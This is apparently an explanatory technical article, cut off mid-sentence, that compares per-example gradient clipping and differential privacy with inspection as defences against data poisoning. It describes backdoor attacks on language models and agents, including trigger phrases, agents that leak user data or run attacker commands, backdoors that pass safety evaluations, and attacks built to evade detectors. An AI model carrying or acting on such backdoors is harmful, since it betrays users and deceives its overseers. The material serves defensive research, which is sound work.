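# Limiting how much each training example can change a model, compared with inspecting examples for corruption

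## How training examples move a model's weights, and how corrupted ones exploit it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers of large models gather much of their data from the open web, where anyone can leave material for a crawler to collect. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe other ways attackers can corrupt data in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. Users of chatbots and spam filters send examples directly to whoever compiles the dataset, and in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, each device sends its own model changes to a central server. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft took down within a day. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists Tay alongside mass mailings that spammers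 used to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In both cases, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new input after its release.

A poisoned model may perform worse, or it may carry a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In both cases, the corrupted examples change the model's weights through the same training process as any other example.

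### One training step

A neural network computes an output from its input and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights. An example is one item of training data, such as a labelled image or a stretch of text. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the example prescribes. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in the text.

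The training program uses the loss to compute a gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The loss on that example falls if each weight moves slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign. The gradient therefore indicates how far and in which direction the example pushes each weight at that point in training.

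Programs rarely act on one example at a time. They take a batch, which may hold a few dozen examples or many thousands, average the gradients, and multiply the average by a small number called the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. With w for the weights, η for the learning rate, B for the number of examples in the batch and g₁ to g_B for their gradients, the update is

w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

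Example i therefore contributes −η × gᵢ / B to the weight update. Since η and B are the same for the whole batch, one example can change the weights more than another only if its gradient is longer, and the formula does not limit a gradient's length.

Suppose a model has a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of four examples with gradients −2, −1, −2 and −3. The average gradient is −2, so the weight rises by 0.2. If an attacker replaces the last example with one whose gradient is +40, the average becomes 8.75 and the weight falls by 0.875, even though the other three examples alone would raise it. Shrinking overly large gradients before averaging them would prevent one example from dominating the update in this way. Most large models are trained with refinements of this formula that rescale the average using a record of earlier steps, but these methods also average the examples'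 gradients first.

A corrupted example with a short gradient can still be effective, however, if the gradient points the right way. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack called Witches' Brew, in which the attacker slightly alters ordinary images until their gradients line up with the gradient that would teach the model a chosen mistake. Each normal training step on those images then also moves the model towards the mistake. Witches' Brew was the first targeted poisoning attack to succeed against a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

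### From one step to the finished model

An example's influence on one step is −η × gᵢ / B, which the training program can compute during that step. Its influence on the finished model is the difference between the model that training produces with the example in the data and the model it would have produced without it. Measuring that exactly would require training again. The two influences can differ greatly, because training may use the same example many times and because an early step changes the weights at which the program computes every later gradient. A small initial effect can grow as training continues, and later examples can also undo it.

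A backdoor may fade with further training or survive it. In federated learning, according to NIST, most backdoors fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly, though attackers can make them last by placing them in the weights that the model uses least. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, corrupted only the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns. The backdoor survived a clean second stage of training that turned each model into an agent able to run commands on a computer. Backdoors also take hold gradually. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on copies of a backdoored language model taken after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples, as the backdoor became more entrenched.

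An attacker cares about the finished model, so Goldblum and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights θ′ that minimise the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the poisoned examples, within some limit on what they may look like, so that the model with weights θ′ gives the answer the attacker wants on a chosen input. Early attacks solved the inner problem exactly, which is feasible for simple models. For neural networks, an attack called MetaPoison instead simulates a stretch of training, which takes a lot of computation. Witches' Brew replaces the simulation with the gradient alignment described above, which considers only single steps, and it works better than MetaPoison with less computation. Many small, well-aimed pushes can thus add up to the model the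 attacker wants, so limiting each push does not by itself limit their combined effect.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers poison training data for different purposes. The oldest kind of poisoning makes the model worse on all sorts of inputs. NIST and Goldblum and colleagues both describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to count those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Cruder versions, in which the attacker only swaps labels, may require corrupting a large share of the training data.

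A targeted error changes the model's answer on one or a few inputs. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of making a speech recognition system misread one particular person's utterance of one particular digit. Attackers can often do this without mislabelling any training examples. To have one photograph of a cat classified as a dog, an attacker can adjust correctly labelled photographs of dogs so that the network's internal representation of each comes close to its representation of the cat. A second term in the optimisation keeps the pixels close to the original, so anyone looking through the training set still sees correctly labelled dogs.

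In a backdoor attack, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. NIST traces the first such attack, BadNets, to 2017. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a backdoor attack on a language model. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker alters a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the prescribed answer to agree with the user. When a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks the trained model, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before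 the question.

The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted tests on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has a rate near 100%, while accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at about 88%. The attacker also wants this accuracy to stay the same, because an owner would notice a drop. Zhang's largest agents, which had 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered tests when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The rate was still above zero when only 0.0005% was poisoned. In other experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

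### Why tests of behaviour can miss a backdoor

One safeguard is to test a model after each update and reject the update if the model gets worse. This works reasonably well against general damage, which, as NIST notes, usually shows up in standard performance figures. It does not detect a backdoor, because the test inputs lack the trigger and the model behaves as it should without it.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent leak a user's data through the tools it operates. The triggers worked on more than 94% of tests in every configuration, yet the models' scores on MT-Bench, a common conversational benchmark, fell by less than 1%. Any rule that judges training examples by test scores can miss such backdoors. For example, one early defence that NIST describes leaves an example out if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, so a backdoor example that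 doesn't affect accuracy would pass.

A tester with no clues has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. Khilar's model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 49,152, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list topics, long templates and cues that carry over from one language to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds dates, tool permissions and stored memories that may not exist in the test environment, and concludes that exhaustive behavioural testing is impossible. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate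 hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that a change of date could set off, which behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The researchers planted the backdoor by editing weights directly, without poisoned data, but testers face the same difficulty with either method.

Testers have a somewhat better chance of finding a backdoor than the arithmetic suggests, because backdoors sometimes go off by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, two-word triggers fired on up to 0.3% of ordinary queries, which would be about 15 in 5,000. A tester who checks for leaks as well as lower scores might catch one. Approximate versions of a trigger can also work, and poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. Microsoft has built a scanner that relies on these facts, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect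 Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). It extracts memorised text from a model and ranks fragments of it as candidate triggers, with no prior knowledge of the backdoor. However, it needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

Results for such searches vary widely, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. According to Khilar, the best published method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, while gradient-based searches in a public competition did about as well as picking random sentences. Khilar's own method compares the weights with those of a trusted original and never runs the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, all on small models. When the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid that measurement, the method failed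 on both models at every setting, and the backdoor still worked every time.

### Bounding and inspection

Limiting how far one data point can move an estimate is an older idea than neural networks. The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a median, or middle value, of 6. If someone changes the 8 to 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.4 and the median stays at 6. Replacing any one of the numbers, with any value, cannot move the median outside the range from 5 to 7. Two replacements can move it to 4 or 8, and three can move it anywhere. Statisticians call the smallest share of corrupted observations that can push an estimate to infinity its breakdown point. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains that the mean has the worst possible breakdown point, because one bad observation is enough, while the median's is one half, the best that any reasonable estimator of a central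 value can reach. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study a finer measure, the furthest that an estimate can move when m of n observations change. For the median of these five numbers, it is 1 when m is 1 and 2 when m is 2.

Robust statistics, pioneered by Peter Huber and Frank Hampel in the 1960s, designs estimators that limit how much any one observation can change the estimate. Huber's founding 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, reprinted as Huber (1992), introduced estimators that lie between the mean and the median. In the best known of them, an observation's pull on the estimate grows with its distance, as in the mean, but only up to a fixed limit. Hampel (1974), *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, supplied a general tool, essentially the derivative of an estimator, which describes how the estimate responds to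 a small amount of contamination at any given point. If that response is bounded, a small amount of contamination can do only limited harm, wherever it falls. The average gradient of a batch is a mean, so its response is unbounded.

There are two broad ways to defend a machine-learning model against poisoned examples, and a developer can use both. Bounding caps how much any example can change the model, so nobody has to identify the corrupt ones, but it restrains clean examples too. Inspection scores the examples, or the updates that devices send in, for signs of corruption, then removes those that look bad and leaves the others their full influence. It relies on corrupt examples differing from clean ones in a way the detector can measure. Goldblum and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that detect poisoning from training routines that resist it, and NIST separates cleaning the data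 from robust training.

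## Capping each example's gradient

The simplest way to bound an example's influence is to shorten its gradient whenever it exceeds a fixed length. The length of a gradient g, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before averaging a batch, the training program replaces each g with

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where C, the cap, is a number that the developer chooses. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction. This is per-example clipping.

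In a batch of B examples, each one now contributes at most C/B to the length of the average gradient. Adding or removing an example changes a plain gradient step by at most ηC/B, if the program divides by the same B either way. Replacing an example can change the step by up to twice as much, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

This limit holds for every possible example, whether a mislabelled image, a subtly altered photograph or a trigger phrase in a language nobody on the team reads. The developer doesn't need a catalogue of past attacks, trusted clean data or a guess about the trigger. An attacker cannot exceed the limit even if they know C.

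The cap also does not have to hurt ordinary training. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, without an attacker on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy was 64.6% with per-example clipping and 58.0% without clipping. They suggest that a few examples with very large gradients had been hindering training. Training took about a third longer with clipping, but the clipped model was already well ahead when the unclipped one finished. On GPT-2, an early language model, the extra time outweighed the gain.

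### A batch of four

Suppose a model has two weights and a batch contains three clean examples and a corrupted one. The cap C is 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Clean | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Clean | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Corrupted | (−12, −16) | 20 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Mean of the four | (−2.4, −3.65) | 4.37 | (0.45, 0.15) |

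Since each step goes against the gradient, the clean examples would lower both weights. Without clipping, the mean gradient is (−2.4, −3.65) and both weights rise, as the attacker wants. Batch clipping, which shortens only the mean, turns it into about (−0.55, −0.84), so the step is smaller but still goes in the attacker's direction. Per-example clipping gives a mean of (0.45, 0.15), so both weights fall.

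The corrupted example still has some effect. If its gradient were zero, the mean would be (0.6, 0.35), so the example shifts the mean by (−0.15, −0.2), which has length 0.25, exactly C/B. Adding a second copy of it to the batch would make the mean (0.24, −0.04), and the second weight would start to move the wrong way.

### What language-model developers clip

Recent training recipes for language models mostly use batch clipping to keep training stable, since one abnormal batch could otherwise change the weights too much. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) document its use in unusual detail in *OPEN-1B*, for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They clipped the gradient of the whole batch at length 1.0. After the warm-up period its median length was 0.128, and clipping took effect on only 0.16% of steps.

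For most of that run, a batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens. A sequence with a gradient of length 500 would have shifted the average by 500/1,152, or about 0.43. That shift is more than three times the average's usual length but too small to trigger the clip. There is no sign that any sequence had such a gradient, but the recipe would have allowed one.

Donaghy and colleagues also skipped five steps whenever the gradient's length exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Training for recent models in the open Olmo family also skips steps with abnormally large gradients, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026). Skipping a step discards the batch's clean examples too, and it catches only corruption that makes the whole batch's gradient very long.

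The thresholds vary widely. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a threshold of 1.0. For a family of multilingual models, *Apertus* (2025) uses 0.1, which is low enough to clip almost every step. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the previous 1,000 gradient lengths.

Batch clipping multiplies every example's gradient by the same factor, so an example that dominates the average before clipping still dominates it afterwards, however low the threshold. Batch clipping can also leave the clean examples with little effect on the model. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual models, recorded a gradient length of 384.6 against a threshold of 1, so clipping at that step shrank every example's contribution about 385-fold.

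*DataGuard* (2026), on hardware for private training, says that one example can change a batch-clipped gradient by at most 2C, where C is the cap on the gradient's length, because the gradient could go from length C in one direction to length C in the opposite direction. With per-example clipping, replacing an example changes the average by at most 2C/B, where B is the batch size, so the limit is B times smaller. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained with per-example clipping throughout pretraining, which is rare. Its batches held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence could contribute at most about 1/518,000 of the cap to the average. A long document could contribute more, because it fills several sequences and each has its own capped gradient.

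Per-example clipping is rare partly because it requires the length of every example's gradient. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, describe the memory this takes as prohibitive for wide models and long texts. Clipping small groups of examples is a less demanding compromise. Large batches often don't fit in memory, so programs already compute gradients group by group and add them up before taking a step. The usual advice is to clip once, after adding them up. Training GPT-2, Nobile and Grohs instead clipped the gradient of each group, with 64 groups of eight sequences. This added almost no overhead, and the model's loss on held-out text was slightly lower at all three learning rates they tried. Their aim was better training, but the method also limits a corrupted sequence's influence to what its group can contribute, and each group is one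 64th of the batch.

### Choosing the cap, and the bias it introduces

A cap limits corrupted examples only if it is close to the length of clean gradients. In the batch of four, a cap of 20 would have changed nothing. A cap far below 1 would not have helped either. With C = 0.1, all four gradients, including the corrupted one, shrink to length 0.1, and their mean becomes (0.045, 0.015), which points in the same direction as with C = 1. If the developer then raises the learning rate tenfold to make up for the smaller steps, ηC/B returns to its value at C = 1.

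Developers largely find the cap C by trial. For AlexNet, Nobile and Grohs chose 45 for individual gradients and 15 for batch averages. Individual gradients are usually longer than their average because differences between examples partly cancel. In theory, the best cap depends on how often extreme gradients occur, which developers rarely know in advance. Nobile and Grohs's proof uses a cap that rises from one example to the next within the batch, but a constant cap seemed to work better in their experiments.

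Clipping can also move weights in the wrong direction when all the data are clean. Suppose that, for some weight, three of every four examples have gradient −1 and the fourth has +5. The true average is +0.5, so the weight should fall. With a cap of 1, the fourth example counts as +1, the average becomes −0.5, and the weight rises. Clipping shrinks large gradients from a legitimate minority just as it would shrink an attacker's. This systematic error is called clipping bias. Clipping after averaging preserves the direction of the average and, as *Clip21* (2023) notes, avoids the severe form of the problem.

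Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026) review research on this bias in *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering*. Lowering the cap generally increases the bias. Chen, Wu and Hong traced it to asymmetry in the gradients. If gradients are spread evenly around their average, the errors from shortening them tend to cancel, but in the example above the long gradients are all on one side. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich showed that some error can remain whatever the cap and the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues found that the bias grows with the variation between examples' gradients. To reduce that variation, Xu and colleagues average each example's gradient over several recent steps before clipping it.

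### Clipping and wrong labels

Early research on whether clipping protects against bad data was about accidental errors. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, asked whether clipping helps when some of a classifier's training labels are randomly wrong. Their proofs cover linear classifiers trained on one example at a time, for which batch clipping and per-example clipping are the same.

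Menon and colleagues showed that clipping in this setting amounts to training with a different loss. The new loss matches the old one until the model gets an example badly wrong, then rises in a straight line, much like the Huber loss. Because it never levels off, a mislabelled example keeps pulling on the model with the largest gradient the cap allows, however implausible its label. They also proved that, for a close relative of the clipped loss, random label errors can make the linear classifier that minimizes that loss no better than guessing, even on some data that a straight line separates perfectly.

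They also trained neural networks using batch clipping with a threshold of 0.1. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, was as follows.

| Training method | No labels corrupted | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 92.4% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary loss with batch clipping | 88.3% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| Menon and colleagues' modified loss | 91.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% |

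The modified loss limits how strongly training responds to the probability that the model gives each label. It levels off as that probability approaches zero, so an example with a very improbable label has hardly any effect on training. This makes it a little like inspection, since an example loses influence when its label conflicts with the current model's predictions. A poisoned example that is easy for the model to learn would keep its influence.

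Later work on label errors adopted this idea and moved the cap from the weights' gradient to the model's predictions. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) caps the model's output scores, and *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on the proposal to clip gradients with respect to predicted probabilities.

Menon and colleagues acknowledge that real data may be less harmful than their worst case, and that the effect of batch clipping is more complicated than a change of loss. Their network experiments did not test per-example clipping. More recent evidence is more favourable to clipping. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studied a training method that estimates gradients by slightly changing the weights and measuring the loss. Clipping raised test accuracy when up to 40% of labels were wrong,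 and mislabelled examples were clipped significantly more often because their estimated gradients were larger. The benefit lasted until about half the labels were wrong. However, random mistakes are easier to withstand than an attack because they pull the model in many directions and partly cancel out.

### From a capped step to a finished model

The limit ηC/B applies to a single step and doesn't restrict the direction of the change. The altered images in Witches' Brew work because their gradients point in the direction the attacker wants, so a cap loose enough to leave clean examples' gradients unchanged may leave theirs unchanged too. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed a backdoor attack to work despite clipping. Standard attacks rely on large gradients, so clipping weakens them. Their attack instead pushes the model's weights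 in the direction that varies least between training runs, where even a small shift is easy to detect.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the model trained on the batch of four has a third weight that matters only when the trigger is present. The clean examples contain no trigger, so their gradients are zero for that weight. A cap of 1 leaves a corrupted example's gradient of (0, 0, −1) unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, that example raises the third weight by 0.025 at each step that includes it, and the clean examples never lower the weight. After 400 such steps the weight would be 10 higher if the gradient stayed the same. In practice the gradient shrinks as the model learns the attacker's answer, but by then the backdoor works.

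The per-step limits also don't simply add up. If two training runs are identical except that one includes a corrupted example, their weights are at most ηC/B apart after the step where that example first appears. Every later gradient then differs between the runs, so the clean examples can widen the gap too.

For some models, later training steps cannot amplify the change a corrupted example makes to the weights. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth (its gradient changes no faster than some rate β as the weights move), and the learning rate is at most 2/β, a plain gradient step on the same examples never pushes two sets of weights further apart. Clipping can break this property, but not in linear models, where Menon and colleagues showed that a clipped gradient is the ordinary gradient of a modified loss that is also convex and smooth. When the property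 holds, a corrupted example that appears k times can shift the final weights by at most kηC/B.

Neural networks have no such protection, because their loss is not convex. Two nearby sets of weights can lie on either side of a ridge in the loss and move toward different minima during training. In general, the gap between them can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ at every step. If ηβ is 0.01, a gap that opens early could grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Actual growth may be far smaller, but the cap alone cannot rule out growth this large.

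The optimiser adds another complication. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative such as AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the recent size of that weight's gradients. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this makes the size of an update insensitive to the scale of the gradients. They found in a trial run that this let small but consistent gradients on the scales used for rounding numbers cause a steady drift, which eventually destabilised training.

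If only corrupted examples affect the weight that responds only to the trigger, a cap ten times lower makes both its gradient and the running measure ten times smaller. Adam divides one by the other, so the update stays almost the same. Muon, another optimiser, has a similar effect on whole blocks of weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rescaling each block's update to a fixed typical size in models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. Per-example clipping still limits an example's share of the average under these optimisers, but ηC/B no longer limits how far the example can move the weights.

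Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the cap's effect over a whole training run. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four language models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using 1 to 50 copies of each. After training, they gave each model the text that came before a planted value and checked whether the model produced the value. They were studying privacy, but a planted value resembles a backdoor because in both cases a few examples teach the model a particular response to a particular prompt.

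With a cap of 1.0 and AdamW, clipping helped when a value had few copies in the training data. It cut the share of values appearing 10 times that LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced from 64.4% to almost zero. But the clipped model still reproduced every value that appeared 50 times, although 50 copies made up only 0.06% of the training examples. In Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the reproduction rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. The rate fell to zero in all four models only when Noor and colleagues also added random noise to the clipped gradients.

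## Adding noise to turn the cap into a guarantee

The cap C limits how much an example can contribute to a single step, but not how much it can change the finished model. Adding random noise to every clipped step provably limits how much any one example can change the probability of each possible outcome of training, although the weights of the two runs may still end up far apart. This kind of limit is called differential privacy (DP). Researchers developed it to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, and *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that it also limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning.

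### The definition

A training procedure that uses random numbers can produce many different models from the same data, some more likely than others. Let M(D) be the model that a procedure M produces from a dataset D. In the standard definition, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) use in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

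Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose S is the set of models that respond to a particular trigger, and clean training would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs. If δ is zero, adding one example can raise that probability from 0.1% to at most 0.11% when ε is 0.1, and to at most 0.74% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the definition gives no useful limit. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much one example can lower a probability too.

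Abadi and colleagues describe δ as the probability that the stricter guarantee, the one without δ, fails. They recommend keeping δ below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. A procedure that published one training example at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, so a δ of 1/N or more can permit a plainly unsafe procedure.

A DP guarantee also has to specify what counts as one change to the training data. Abadi and colleagues count adding or removing one example as one change, so replacing an example counts as two. Ma and colleagues count a replacement as one. In VaultGemma, the unit that changes is a sequence of tokens, not a whole document.

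### Why the guarantee needs both noise and a cap

Suppose training involves no randomness and D and D′ lead to different models. Let S contain only the model that D produces. The probability that training produces this model is 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ whatever the value of ε, and it guarantees nothing when δ is that large.

Adding noise makes the range of likely results with a given example overlap with the range without it. Suppose that, for a single weight, the clipped gradients of the clean examples in a batch add up to 10. With a cap of 1, an extra example can raise the sum to 11 at most. The program then adds a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The noisy sum usually lands between 6 and 14 without the extra example and between 7 and 15 with it, so a sum of 12 is weak evidence either way. Someone who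 starts from even odds and uses the best rule, answering "present" whenever the sum exceeds 10.5, will be right about 55% of the time. If the standard deviation were 1, they would be right 69% of the time.

The cap makes it possible to choose how much noise to add. Without it, an example's contribution could be any size, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. For instance, an attacker could submit an example with a gradient of 1,000, which would stand out clearly from noise with a standard deviation of 4.

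Abadi and colleagues considered training normally and adding noise once, to the finished weights, but rejected this for neural networks. In general, nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can move a neural network's final weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would make the model useless. Such limits do exist for simpler models with convex losses, and the learners that Ma and colleagues attacked in their experiments add noise only once, either to the finished model or to the loss function before training.

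### DP-SGD, step by step

Abadi and colleagues' method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats the first five of these operations at every training step.

1. The program goes through the N training examples and puts each one in the batch independently with probability q. The batch size varies from step to step around an average of B = qN.
2. It computes the gradient of each example in the batch and clips it to length C.
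3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. To each entry of the sum it adds a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by B, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.
6. When training ends, a routine called the privacy accountant works out an ε and a δ for the whole run.

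In the notation used earlier, with b for the number of examples actually drawn, the update is

w_new = w_old − η × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_b) + noise) / B

In the batch of four from the previous section, the clipped gradients add up to (1.8, 0.6). With C = 1 and σ = 1, there is about a 27% chance that noise would push the second entry below zero and move the second weight the wrong way. Larger batches reduce this problem because the noise in the sum doesn't grow with the batch. A hundred copies of the same batch would give a sum of (180, 60), so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hardly matter.

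Raising the cap C increases the noise proportionally, but setting it too low distorts the average gradient, as it does without noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training.

Random sampling strengthens the guarantee. If each step includes a given example with probability q = 0.01, that example is absent from about 99% of steps, and nobody outside the training run knows which ones. For small ε, sampling multiplies the ε of each step by roughly q.

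The accountant then combines the privacy losses from thousands of steps. The loss at each step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed result with the example and its probability without it. Adding up the worst loss from every step would give a huge ε. But the losses are random and partly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. Abadi and colleagues' accountant tracks the moments of the loss, which are averages that describe its whole distribution, and converts them to ε and δ only at the end. The resulting ε grows with the square root of the number of steps.

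"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, the best earlier general method gives an ε of 9.34, and the paper's method gives 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the figures are 24.22 and 2.55. Both methods analyze the same training, so a large published ε can result from a loose proof or from weak protection.

This accounting method also handles the growth of small differences, which prevented the cap alone from giving a guarantee. The method compares how likely each dataset is to produce the same complete path of weights, from the first step to the last. At each step, both probabilities are calculated from the same weights, so they differ only because of the extra example's clipped gradient. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on how sharply the loss surface might drive two separate runs apart. Adam's rescaling doesn't weaken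 the guarantee either, because Adam computes its updates from gradients that already contain the noise, and further processing of a differentially private result cannot make it less private.

### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

Ma and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the whole training set, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise values drawn. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k examples. They represent the attacker's aim with a cost function, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The cost could be the distance between the trained weights and weights the attacker prefers, or the model's error on inputs the attacker has labelled. Because training is random, the attacker can only try to lower the expected cost J, the average over all possible draws of the noise.

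Start with one changed example, a cost that is never negative, and δ = 0. If D₁ is the dataset after the change, then

J(D₁) ≥ e^(−ε) × J(D)

For any number a, the models whose cost exceeds a form a set S, so by the definition of DP, the probability of a cost above a is at most e^ε times as high under D as under D₁. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that plots, for each a, the probability of exceeding a. The curve for D is never more than e^ε times as high as the curve for D₁, so the area under it is at most e^ε times as large, and J(D) ≤ e^ε × J(D₁).

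An attack on k examples is a chain of k single changes, with a slightly different dataset after each. Each link can multiply the expected cost by e^(−ε) at worst, so after k changes

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D)

Solving for k gives the smallest attack that could divide the expected cost by a factor τ:

k ≥ ⌈(ln τ)/ε⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303. A tenfold reduction therefore needs at least 24 changed examples when ε is 0.1, but only 2 when ε is 2.

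For a backdoor, the cost could be the share of triggered tests on which the backdoor fails. This share is close to 100% after clean training, and a tenfold reduction to 10% would mean an attack success rate of 90%. Ma and colleagues also prove a matching bound for costs that are never positive, which is often more useful here. If the cost is minus the attack success rate, the expected success rate can rise by a factor of at most e^(kε). Going from 0.1% to 90% requires a 900-fold rise. The table gives the smallest number of changed examples that each bound allows, with δ = 0.

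| ε | Tenfold lower cost | Success rate from 0.1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

No attack can do better than these figures, but an attack of that size may still fail. For a given ε, the figures don't depend on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset does make a small ε easier to reach, because each example is less likely to enter any given batch.

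DP-SGD uses normally distributed noise, so its δ is never exactly zero, and this weakens the result. Suppose that the cost lies between 0 and some maximum c. One change now gives J(D₁) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(D) − cδ), and chaining k changes gives

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) × (J(D) + A) − A, where A = cδ/(e^ε − 1)

With δ = 0, the expected cost can shrink but never reach zero. With a positive δ, the theorem's lower bound on the cost reaches zero once k is large enough, and the theorem then no longer limits how far the cost can fall. If δ is 0.00001 and the clean cost is at its maximum, the bound reaches zero at 93 changed examples for ε = 0.1 and at 7 for ε = 2. With fewer changes, δ matters less, and a tenfold reduction in cost at ε = 0.1 still takes at least 24 changed examples.

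The theorem applies to any differentially private learner, not only those that use gradients. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies it to small decision trees, which classify an input by a short series of questions about it. Their method adds randomness when it chooses the questions and labels the final groups. They used the privacy guarantee to derive limits on the trees' expected accuracy and on the success of backdoors. They report that, in earlier research on ordinary trees of the same depth, changing four examples was often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

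### Group privacy

Chaining works on the definition of DP itself as well as on an attacker's cost. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one change, then for k changes it is differentially private with parameters

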